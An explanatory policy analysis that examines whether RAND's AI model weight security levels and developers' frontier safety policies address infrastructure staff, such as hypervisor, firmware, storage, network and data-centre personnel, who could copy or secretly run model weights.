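# Do AI Security Levels and Developers' Safety Policies Cover the Staff Who Run the Hardware?

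## Who can reach an AI model from beneath the software that checks permissions?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a company promises for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Many of these promises concern the security of the model itself. Readers often compare them with the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). The report matches each level to the strength of attacker it should stop. The levels are for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

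A model's weights are files stored on machines that infrastructure staff run. These staff control the layers beneath the application: the hypervisor, firmware, storage, network, remote console and physical machines. Some work for the developer, others for a cloud provider or contractor. Many have no account with the model or permission to use it, but they don't need either to reach the weights, because they control the equipment that runs the permission-checking software. How much control they have, and who would notice them using it, varies by layer.

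### Why a copy matters

Copying a frontier model costs far less than training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two other things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

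Whoever holds a copy of the weights is also outside the developer's control. Usage limits, filters, account bans and monitoring are part of the service around the model, and a copy runs without that service. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but further training can remove them. Nobody can recall a copy, and RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

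Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than most trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but their security then depends heavily on the people who run those servers. RAND also expected the size of frontier models, which reaches terabytes, to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems most convincing when an outsider is pulling data across the internet. A team that backs up a data center routinely moves terabytes, so one more large copy may not stand out.

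There is usually more than one copy of a model to guard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes training runs that last weeks or months on hardware that fails daily and sometimes hourly. The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which the run can resume after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls checkpoints "a portable copy of the model" and finds that existing standards do too little to control access to them.

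### The layers and who runs them

Customers and the developer's own researchers reach the model through the application layer, where a gateway checks the account, applies limits and passes each request to a server. The developer's platform team usually administers this layer and decides which accounts may do what. The layer's typical record is the query log, which lists requests sent to the model through its normal interface. Guo and Tomlinson treat logging queries and responses as a key first step against distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on a model's answers. Someone who reads the weights as a file sends no request through the gateway, so the log does not record the access.

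Beneath the application, the operating system controls which programs may open which files. Its administrators can open nearly all files, change their permissions and install software. The system can log administrators' sign-ins, their use of elevated rights and, if file auditing is on, each time someone opens a sensitive file. An administrator with full rights can normally also alter the logs on that machine, so careful organizations send a copy to a store that another team runs.

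The next layer down is often a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and controls them all. According to *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), also from NIST, hypervisor administrators can start, pause and stop virtual machines and take snapshots, which are saved images of a machine's state. They can also move a running machine, including its memory, to another host, and move its files between storage locations without interrupting it. None of this requires an account inside the virtual machine, so its operating system may not log these actions.

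Chandramouli recommends placing security monitoring outside the virtual machine, partly because an attack on the machine's operating system would also disable any tool that depends on it. The outside tool reads processor state, memory and network traffic through the hypervisor. The hypervisor's administrators could see the same data, including model weights if these pass through the server's memory on their way to the AI chips. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated while in use, aims to limit what they can see. Chandramouli also wants management tools to compile logs and alert administrators when a virtual machine's configuration changes, but the person who made the change may be among those alerted. The same recommendations would let an organization deny an administrator access to particular sensitive machines without affecting the rest of the job.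 Some AI clusters run directly on physical machines without a hypervisor, so they don't have this layer of access.

Servers also carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when its operating system is off. Administrators can restart a crashed server without traveling to the data center, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) notes that the accompanying software lets them manage many servers at once. Through the BMC they can turn the power off and on, change start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level code built into servers, network cards and AI chips that runs before and beneath the operating system. Firmware persists when somebody reinstalls the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson add that it can survive a disk replacement.

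The server operations team usually runs the controllers, and hardware vendors write much of the firmware. The controller's own event log and whatever logs the separate management network keeps are the records of a session on the controller. The server's ordinary logs normally miss these sessions, which may take place while the operating system is not running. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, warned in joint guidance with NSA that owners often overlook hardened credentials, firmware updates and network separation for the controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation is concerned that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

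Model weights are kept in storage when no one is using them. Storage administrators create volumes (the units of disk space that servers treat as drives), expand them, replicate them to other sites, take snapshots and restore lost data. Backup administrators, sometimes the same people, keep further copies for weeks or years. Both have authority over whole volumes and needn't know that one of the files inside is a model. The storage system and the backup software each log jobs with the account, time, source and destination, though the detail depends on the product and its settings. NIST's *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (2020) observed that storage had received "relatively limited attention" in security compared with computing and networks, even though a storage breach can do as much harm. NIST released a draft revision, *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (2026),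 for public comment in July 2026.

Network engineers configure the switches, routers and firewalls that connect all of this. They decide which machines can talk to each other, and they can copy traffic to a monitoring point for troubleshooting, though encryption between machines limits what the copy would reveal. Their work leaves configuration logs on the devices, and flow records show which machines exchanged data and how much. Those records are most complete at the network's edge, where Guo and Tomlinson call for monitoring and logging at the nodes that carry data in and out. They are less complete inside a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the inspection points found in ordinary networks "simply don't exist" in the networks that join AI chips.

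The last layer is physical access to the room that holds the hardware. Guards control the doors, facilities staff run power and cooling, and technicians swap failed drives, cables and AI chips. A technician's authority comes from a badge and a work order and may not involve a computer account. Badge readers, cameras, repair tickets and parts inventories record the work, and building security or the maintenance desk usually keeps these records. Software logs show at most that a component went offline. The two NIST documents that describe the upper layers don't cover this one. Chandramouli leaves physical access out of scope, and Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the supply chain and operations personnel to a separate effort.

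### A request and a copy

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company asks a model to summarize a claim. The gateway accepts her account, and she gets the summary. Later, a storage administrator's nightly job copies the volume that holds the model's weights to a backup system. Both people act within their authority, but the two events leave quite different traces.

| Record | The analyst's request | The administrator's copy | Who can usually alter the record |
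|---|---|---|---|
| Query log | Account, time, and often the prompt and answer | Nothing | The developer's platform team |
| Operating system log on the model's server | Routine activity by the model service | Nothing, if the storage system makes the copy itself | Server administrators |
| Hypervisor management log | Nothing | An entry only if the job takes its snapshot through the hypervisor | Hypervisor administrators |
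| Storage and backup logs | Normally nothing: the weights are already loaded on the AI chips | Job, account, time, source and destination | Storage and backup administrators |
| Network flow records | A small exchange with the gateway | A large transfer, if the copy crosses the network | Network engineers |
| Badge and camera records | Nothing | Nothing, unless somebody handles the backup media | Building security |

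The analyst received a few hundred words and left a detailed entry in a log that she can't alter. The administrator's job made another complete copy of the weights, and the main evidence of it is in a log that the administrator's own team runs. An organization can fix that weakness by forwarding storage logs, as the system writes them, to a store that a separate team controls. Even then, the log would show only that a copy was made, in an entry that looks the same every night. To learn whether anything was wrong, a reviewer would have to compare the copy with an approved schedule and trace it to its destination.

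If the developer encrypts the weights before they reach the storage system and keeps the keys out of the storage staff's control, the storage administrators can't run the file in the backup. Encryption that the storage system applies to its own disks protects against a stolen drive but not against those administrators, because the system decrypts the data for any authorized reader and the administrators decide who is authorized.

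### Several employers, one machine

A developer could own its data center and employ everyone mentioned so far. If it rents instead, to avoid the cost and delay of building, the layers are divided among several companies. Typically, the developer runs the application and perhaps the operating system, while a cloud provider owns the servers and runs the hypervisor, management controllers, storage and network. The provider may lease space from a data center operator, whose staff look after the doors, power and cooling. A hardware vendor supplies the firmware and may send its own engineers for difficult faults, while a maintenance contractor replaces ordinary parts. In this arrangement, the insurance analyst's summary depends on the staff of five companies, and she has a contract with at most one of them.

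According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that its unreleased weights stayed within OpenAI and its technology partner Microsoft. That statement is too old to show who hosts OpenAI's models today, but it illustrates that a promise to keep weights in-house can include a second company's systems and staff.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities. Users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators need protection from the code that tenants run. Logs are also divided. The developer holds the query log and the cloud provider holds the hypervisor and storage logs, so the developer learns about a provider's copying only as far as the product or contract allows. The Foundation for American Innovation avoided most of this problem by limiting its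 analysis to a data center with one owner and one tenant, and it acknowledges that other ownership models add complications.

It also becomes unclear who counts as an insider. The word means a person with authorized access who might misuse it, but it doesn't specify who must authorize the access. Guo and Tomlinson's account of AI data centers includes trusted employees, contractors and administrators among insiders. A developer that writes "our employees and contractors" may mean only people it pays itself. That would exclude a storage administrator at the cloud provider, who has more practical access to the weights than most of the developer's staff.

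### Grading what a document covers

The layers have different staff, so a policy can cover the data center's doors in detail but omit its firmware. Each grade below therefore applies to one layer in one document. The sample sentences are invented for an imaginary developer.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented sentence | Why it earns the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | The wording mentions the layer or its staff | "Two engineers must approve any firmware update on servers that hold model weights." | It mentions firmware |
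| Implied | General wording reaches them | "Nobody may copy model weights without written approval, on any system." | It mentions no layer, but a storage administrator is somebody |
| By reference | The document leaves the matter to an outside standard | "Our hosting providers maintain ISO/IEC 27001 certification." | The content lies in an international security standard |
| Excluded | The document puts the layer out of scope | "This policy does not apply to facilities that our cloud providers operate." | It rules the layer out |
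| Silent | Nothing reaches the layer | "Employees need a manager's approval to query unreleased models." | It concerns the application alone |

Implied and Silent are the hardest pair to tell apart, since a generous reader could stretch almost any promise of "strong security" to cover everything. The rule is to take an ordinary task of the layer's staff, such as the nightly backup, and ask whether a person who followed the company's sentence as written would have to do that task differently. If so, the grade is Implied; otherwise, it is Silent. "We protect our models with industry-leading safeguards" is Silent on storage, because the backup could run as before. "Only staff with a documented need may have access to model weights" is Implied, because someone would have to document the storage administrator's need or take the access away.

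The grade also depends on who employs the person. "Our employees may access weights only with approval" is Implied for a storage administrator who works for the developer and Silent for one who works for the cloud provider. Where two readings are equally natural, the grade is Silent, because a company can choose the narrower reading later. Grades measure what a policy covers, not how strict it is. A company that mentions firmware only to promise a yearly review of it earns Named, and so does one that requires two people to approve every update.

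## How do RAND's security levels treat insiders?

RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers in 2024. The first two, SL1 and SL2, are meant to keep out outsiders, and SL3 is the first to count insiders among the attackers. All five levels address only the theft of a model's weights, so they offer less protection against an insider who uses or alters a model without stealing the weights.

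### Building the levels

RAND drew mainly on interviews. Its methodology chapter lists 32 experts: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The conclusion gives the number as 31 without explaining the difference. None of these groups is made up of people who run data centers, though some of the security experts may have run one.

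The team sorted attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by their money, time, skill and access. It also compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The team included a vector if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

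Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a well-defended AI developer should do better than they suggest. They aren't strict averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks. Opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the areas where infrastructure staff are most likely to matter, but the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

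RAND looked at which attackers scored above 1 on a vector and placed the countermeasures at the lowest level meant to stop those attackers. It then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level has a definition, which names the attackers it should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures the team estimated to be the minimum. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company that claims SL3 could therefore mean that it would stop SL3's attackers, or only that it has adopted SL3's measures.

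| Attackers | Resources | Level | What the level should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Likely thwart most professional attacks that take moderate effort or have no particular target |
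| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4 | Likely thwart most of these institutions' standard operations |
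| OC5, the top institutions at full effort | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, skills years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Why insiders arrive at SL3

RAND defined OC1 and OC2 as attackers without existing access to the organization, so no employee fits either category. RAND acknowledges that SL2's threat model therefore leaves out insiders, who are "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. Some SL2 measures would still hamper an employee, such as logging every sensitive interaction in a store that accepts new entries but no edits. But the whole relevant development team may have access, and SL2 has no program for detecting employees who have turned against the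 company.

The scores also point to SL3. The human intelligence category covers attacks that work through people, and its five vectors scored as follows.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting a trained agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage (pressure through investors or partners) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
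| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The estimated chance of successful bribery rises from at most 20 percent for OC2 attackers to between 60 and 80 percent for OC3 attackers. Under the team's rule, countermeasures against bribery therefore belong in SL3.

RAND's OC3 category covers a syndicate with ten professionals and a million dollars as well as a disgruntled employee who has neither. RAND groups them because robust defenses against each require a comparable investment. The defenses only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes measures against both.

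At SL3, the defender has to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, either as an employee or through an unpublished software flaw. Measures that stop an employee from copying the weights also stop an outsider who has taken over the employee's account. The benchmark therefore includes two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. One layer against the storage administrator whose nightly job copies the weights might be control over who can read the volume, and the other might be encryption with keys that another team holds.

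The grouping makes the scores harder to read. Each score describes the most capable actor in its category, so the 4 for bribery at OC3 may reflect a syndicate that buys an employee, and it doesn't show what an employee could do alone. The grouping also makes the order of the levels reflect the cost of defense more than the order in which a company is likely to face each threat. A company can reach SL2, and be ready for a stranger with $10,000 to spend, before it has done much to guard against its own staff.

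RAND mostly uses "insider" to mean the developer's own employees. Its examples are disgruntled employees and a senior member of the research team, and its OC3 definition refers to insiders "within the organization." Its list of attack vectors puts vendors under supply chain attacks, and maintenance and cleaning staff under physical access. On the natural reading, a cloud provider's storage administrator is a supply chain risk. This matters because the limits and screening rules that follow are largely written for employees. The administrator's employer falls under a separate SL3 rule, which requires any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the developer's own.

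### How many people may have access

At SL3 the developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights and also makes the access less useful for copying. Most users, including the public, reach the model only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as sending text and receiving text. More flexible access requires a concrete need, and the benchmark caps the number of people who may have it:

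- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data can come out.
- Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where storage devices can't enter or leave.
- Up to 20 people may make copies of the weights.

Nobody keeps permanent access, and permissions need periodic renewal. RAND doesn't explain how it arrived at the three numbers.

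The output limit shows how numbers of people and technical controls work together. In one of the report's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a model of 1 terabyte. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may still be useful and advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time to about eight years. Since the allowances of several people add up, the developer also needs a firm cap on the number of accounts. (The example suggests 50, which sits awkwardly with the limit of 100 people.)

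The rules are strictest for copying the weights. Several people must approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the developer must record it. Applied literally, this rule would require a new approval for the storage administrator's backup every night unless the developer excluded the weights from it. A hypervisor administrator uses none of the approved interfaces, so a developer could correctly leave her out of both the 100-person and 50-person counts, although she may be able to reach the same data through the hypervisor.

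Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of authorized people aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The 20-person limit on copying is close to the stricter view, while the limit of 100 is well above it. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and access, because a researcher who can't extract the weights is less dangerous than one who can.

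That answer depends on output limits, which the experts also disputed. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. If the skeptics are right, the case for a much shorter list of people is stronger. Neither view determines who belongs on the list, because the experts were asked about authorized access, and infrastructure staff may be able to get access without authorization.

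### Screening and monitoring staff

The SL3 benchmark includes an insider threat program based on US government guidance. The developer runs background checks on all employees and extensively screens those with access to the weights or "any sensitive systems" every six months. That phrase would cover the developer's own server and storage administrators if the developer classes their systems as sensitive. Employees learn how to report suspicious behavior and know that the developer monitors interactions with the weights, which should deter some of them from misusing their access. The outside team that tests the developer's defenses receives employee credentials so that it can simulate insider attacks.

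Reports from colleagues are useful but incomplete. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Recruiters can also hide who they are and fit their story to an employee's beliefs, so screening for disloyalty could easily miss someone who helps a hostile state while thinking he is serving a good cause.

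At SL4, the program splits into two tiers. The broader tier covers every employee with access to internal resources such as the network or the code, and should match the US National Insider Threat Policy, which applies to agencies that handle classified information. People with direct access to the weights face stricter treatment, modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program that the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND expects the stricter treatment to involve some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The benchmark adds occasional integrity tests for employees. RAND concedes it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, though at least some forms have deterred it.

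A researcher on the isolated network clearly has direct access. A storage administrator who controls the volume but never opens the file could belong in either tier, because the benchmark doesn't make clear what "direct access" covers. A developer that assigned tiers by job title would probably put the administrator in the broader one.

### Using the model without stealing it

RAND analyzes only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights (mimicry includes distillation). It does not cover protecting a model from tampering, keeping it available, or preventing misuse of its normal interfaces. In its scores, RAND likewise counts an attack as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights.

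Suppose a server administrator at a developer secretly runs an unreleased model on the company's own chips for his own purposes. He escapes the usual limits and monitoring, as someone with a stolen copy would. But no weights have left the company, so the theft at the center of RAND's analysis hasn't happened. A cap on outgoing data would do little to stop him, because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The developer also already has the many chips needed to use a model on a large scale, which a thief would have to find elsewhere.

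Someone with authority over the machines could also tamper with the model, or the software around it, so that it secretly favored him while everyone else kept relying on it. RAND considers such tampering only as a possible step toward theft.

The restriction to theft is reasonable given the report's subject, and it keeps an already long list manageable. But it matters a great deal if the concern is that an insider will seize a model's power for himself, because theft is only one way to do that and may not be the easiest.

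Some of the measures against theft would also help against secret use. At SL3, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that escapes monitoring. The developer also frequently compares its security software with a trusted reference copy, and RAND notes that the same technique could protect the integrity of the whole system. Other measures are narrower. At SL4, confidential computing lets only audited code handle the weights and only the model's response leave, which protects the weights but doesn't control who may query the model. A high security level is therefore good evidence of protection against theft but much weaker evidence of protection against secret use.

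### When the leaders approve

One of RAND's attack vectors, "organizationally approved access," involves insiders at the top of the organization. An attacker gets in with the knowing cooperation of some or all of the executives, and might pay the organization for access, often covertly. The report's only example is Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court authorization, which is rather different from a company secretly selling access. Organizational leverage is a separate vector, in which an investor or partner pressures or deceives the company and the leaders may not realize it.

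RAND's team gave approved access a score of 2 for OC3 attackers, meaning a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, and put the chance for OC5 attackers above 80 percent. Because the OC3 score is above 1, the team's rule would put countermeasures in SL3. But the SL3 benchmark relies on the leaders themselves, since employees report security risks to leadership and an executive is among the people who approve a copy of the weights.

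An outside check appears only at SL4, where employees have instructions for reporting to a body such as the FBI if a senior official is involved in illegitimate access. At that level the company also vets its investors, and the security team can veto network, product and workplace decisions that would weaken security.

These measures address leaders who give someone else access. The scheme would not cover a chief executive who told staff to run the model for his private purposes without moving the weights. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI organizations to carry out themselves, so the people who decide whether to adopt the controls are also the people the controls would have to restrain.

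### What the 2026 report changes

On July 20, 2026, RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind AI models, in a report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. It renamed the 2024 levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each new level builds on the old ones, so ISL3 includes the weight measures of WSL3 by default, but a company may aim for different levels, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The attacker definitions are unchanged, and insiders remain in OC3 with crime syndicates, with the same justification.

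The new report does change the account of how people leak information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. An employee can unintentionally give away an important idea in a conversation or a conference talk. Two of the six new vectors are elicitation, in which someone draws information out of a person through conversation, and risks from former employees.

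The 2026 experts thought former employees were a feasible source of leaks even for OC1 attackers. In 2024, every human intelligence vector for weights scored 1 at both OC1 and OC2. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the team converted the 2026 experts' yes-or-no judgments to a five-point scale. Formal insider threat programs still begin at the third level. Below that, a company relies mostly on ordinary security practice and on giving people only the information they need.

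Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat a person with legitimate access as acting without authorization if they pass an insight to an unauthorized party, whatever their credentials allow. The same note describes insider threats as a distinct category of attack, but none of the nine categories has that name. The closest is human intelligence. The new list of vectors keeps organizational leverage but leaves out organizationally approved access, which was the only vector about leaders who knowingly cooperate.

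The new report covers infrastructure staff somewhat more explicitly. It notes that companies must share many techniques with engineers, IT staff and DevOps personnel (who deploy and operate software), and that the risk grows with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. These staff are closer to a server administrator than to the senior researcher in the OC3 definition. The report's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Internal AI tools can undermine this, because a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may accidentally show an employee material from a compartment he has no permission to enter.

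At ISL4 and ISL5, the measures include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may need government help with some of them. Their report is limited to theft, leakage and unauthorized replication, and it addresses integrity only where it affects confidentiality. An insider who secretly runs a model on the company's own machines, or tampers with it there, is still outside the main scope of both reports.

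## Which RAND measures reach hypervisor, firmware, storage and physical staff?

From SL1 onward, RAND's benchmarks cover the data center building and the storage that holds the weights. They add quick firmware patching at SL2. They never name hypervisors, but from SL2 a general rule on security-sensitive changes covers the people who run them. These levels apply to the developer's own staff. For a cloud provider's staff, coverage of everything except the building begins only at SL3 and depends mostly on one rule about suppliers.

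### What a word search finds

Searching the full 2024 report for four words gives a rough idea of how much attention RAND paid to the lower layers.

| Word | In the five benchmarks | Elsewhere in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Firmware | The patching rules at SL2 and SL3 | Attack examples: signing keys, unaudited components in AI software, flawed server firmware |
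| Administrator | Nowhere | Once, about an administrator opening another user's account |
| Cloud | SL1 to SL4 | Attack examples, such as misconfigured storage and weak passwords |

The search slightly understates the coverage because RAND sometimes describes infrastructure staff in other words. At SL2, site reliability engineers (who keep large systems running) and employees who "manage storage configuration" receive training on configuration errors. The list of attack vectors also mentions DevOps staff.

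"Cloud" is the most informative of the four terms. At SL1, RAND notes that organizations gain a variety of defenses simply by using modern cloud platforms, and its benchmark has them keep the weights mainly with standard providers. At SL2, keeping weights in a standard provider's data center automatically satisfies the rule that guards admit only authorized people. At SL3, a standard service is no longer enough, because the cloud network must be dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon runs for US government work. At SL4, RAND doubts that standard providers can meet the requirements at all, and the word "cloud" does not appear at SL5.

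### Grades for each layer

Because the levels are cumulative, a grade can't fall as the level rises. The first six rows apply if the developer employs the staff, and the last two if a cloud provider does.

| Layer | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Firmware | Silent | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Remote console | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
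| Storage | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Network | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Physical machines | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cloud provider's staff, physical machines | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cloud provider's staff, all other layers | Silent | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied |

The SL1 grades for hypervisors and consoles depend on what "access" means. At that level, the developer gives only relevant groups of employees access to the weights and requires a second login factor for accounts with sensitive access. A hypervisor administrator has no permission to use the weights, but her position may let her reach them. "Access" could mean either permission or the ability to reach the weights, so the grade is Silent.

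SL2 is clearer because it defines "sensitive interactions" to include direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system." That covers a hypervisor's settings and the start-up settings that an engineer changes through a management controller. An engineer who changes either must therefore work from the internal network or a virtual private network and log in with a hardware security key, and the change is recorded.

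SL2's only measure for a provider's staff is a review of vendors, whose security standards must comply with the developer's requirements. Those requirements could mean every SL2 rule or only what the developer puts in its contracts, so SL2's grade is Silent. The SL3 supplier rule mentions providers' employees and the weights, so its grade is Implied.

Storage and network are rated Named at SL1 because RAND lists the main data storage system among the assets that need access control and calls for a firewall. At every level, the network rules mostly concern the equipment's settings and traffic rather than the engineers who configure it.

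Outside standards supply some of the detail missing from the benchmarks. SL3 adopts the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. SL4 adds controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security program for cloud services. RAND asks the developer to implement these controls, even though the program was designed for cloud providers. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given to top secret material.

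### Hypervisors and remote consoles

SL3 requires two people to approve updates to sensitive code and security staff to review every sensitive action before it goes ahead. RAND accepts that the review may cause a significant delay. Read literally, the review requirement would make an engineer wait for a reviewer before changing a hypervisor setting during an outage.

The wording fits routine operations less well. Moving a virtual machine to another host changes no code and perhaps no configuration file, and RAND doesn't address whether taking a snapshot of a machine with weights in its memory counts as direct access to them. The SL2 rule on copies helps because it applies the storage requirements to every copy of the weights on the organization's network, including untracked ones, and requires the developer to either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search for them. A snapshot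 that contains the weights is a copy under this rule, but a search would have to be thorough enough to find it.

SL3 also forbids storing the weights, or secrets that protect them such as encryption keys, on machines that run less secure applications. RAND specifically rules out machines shared with other organizations, which are common in the cloud, because another customer could gain access to the weights or secrets. In January 2024, for example, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that allowed one program to read data another had left in an AI chip's memory, possibly including weights. A dedicated machine protects the developer from other customers, but the provider may still run a hypervisor on it, with the same administrators.

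At SL4 the developer uses confidential computing where it is available, the first measure meant to limit what a machine's own administrators can see. Remote consoles also become much harder to use, because the developer removes every means of communication that the permitted uses of the model don't require. All connections to the outside pass through specialized hardware that accepts only requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it, so it blocks console sessions from outside.

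How much this restricts staff depends on where the developer draws the boundary of what RAND calls the protected setup, which can be a single device or a whole data center. With a single device, the server operations team is outside the boundary and loses its remote console. With a whole data center, engineers in the building can keep using their remote consoles, and the SL4 restrictions apply only to traffic that leaves the building.

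At SL5, only production-critical connections to the isolated network remain, and people do everything else locally and in person. RAND applies this rule even when the system is down, giving the example of refusing to connect an outside device to debug a critical failure. Management controllers exist largely so that engineers can do such work remotely.

### Firmware: a deadline, then an audit

At SL2 and SL3, RAND sets deadlines for installing security updates, including updates to firmware and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Its example deadlines at SL2 are 21 days for production systems and 7 for personal devices, and a machine that misses its deadline loses access until it is updated. For critical updates at SL3, the example deadlines are 7 days for production systems and 2 for personal devices.

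Fast patching protects mainly against outsiders who exploit known flaws. It doesn't limit who may install firmware or require anyone to check what they installed, so the server operations team could meet every deadline with one engineer working alone. The two-person rule for sensitive code would close that gap, since firmware is code that affects the security of the system. SL3 also requires frequent comparison of "all software relevant to the security of the weights" with a trusted reference copy. RAND doesn't repeat there that firmware is included, so a developer that checked nothing below the operating system could think it had complied.

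The rules can also conflict. Seven days is short for a firmware update that needs two approvals, a security review and probably a restart of machines in the middle of a training run. RAND doesn't explain which requirement should take priority.

A deadline for patching also doesn't help until a patch exists. RAND describes PixieFail, a set of flaws found in January 2024 in widely used open-source code for the firmware that starts a computer. An attacker on the local network could use them to run code on the machine. Many vendors had built the code into their products and each had to issue its own fix, so the flaws became public before every vendor had issued one.

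SL4 goes further and requires source-code auditing of all hardware used in devices. This is the only rule that requires anyone to look inside the firmware, though it doesn't use the word. The code usually belongs to the vendor, so a developer would need the vendor's cooperation or an auditor the vendor trusts. RAND calls network cards and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) "currently a particularly large gap." The gap is serious because GPUs hold the weights while the model runs and network cards carry them between machines. If the gap was as wide in 2024 as RAND suggests, an ordinary AI cluster could not have met this part of SL4.

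For SL5, hardware that the developer doesn't make itself must be recommended by a highly reliable source, such as on a short list from the national security community. Engineers must also formally verify the components most critical to the weights, proving mathematically that each design does what its specification requires.

### Storage, backups and emergency keys

From SL1, the developer must log access to the weights or to the storage unit that holds them. At SL2, the weights may exist only on servers and must be encrypted, and nobody may copy them so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system." These requirements apply to every copy, so a backup system that receives the weights needs the same encryption and access control as the original.

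RAND treats stray copies as a common weakness. Its list of attacks includes backups the security team forgot or never properly secured, leftover training checkpoints, and copies a researcher meant to delete. Experts scored this vector 2 out of 5 even for amateurs, and 5 for the two strongest classes of attacker. One example is Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment that attackers exploited.

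The SL2 training for storage staff aims to prevent mistakes, which is a reasonable priority because RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token granted more permissions than intended. Training might prevent similar errors, but it wouldn't stop a storage administrator from deliberately copying data.

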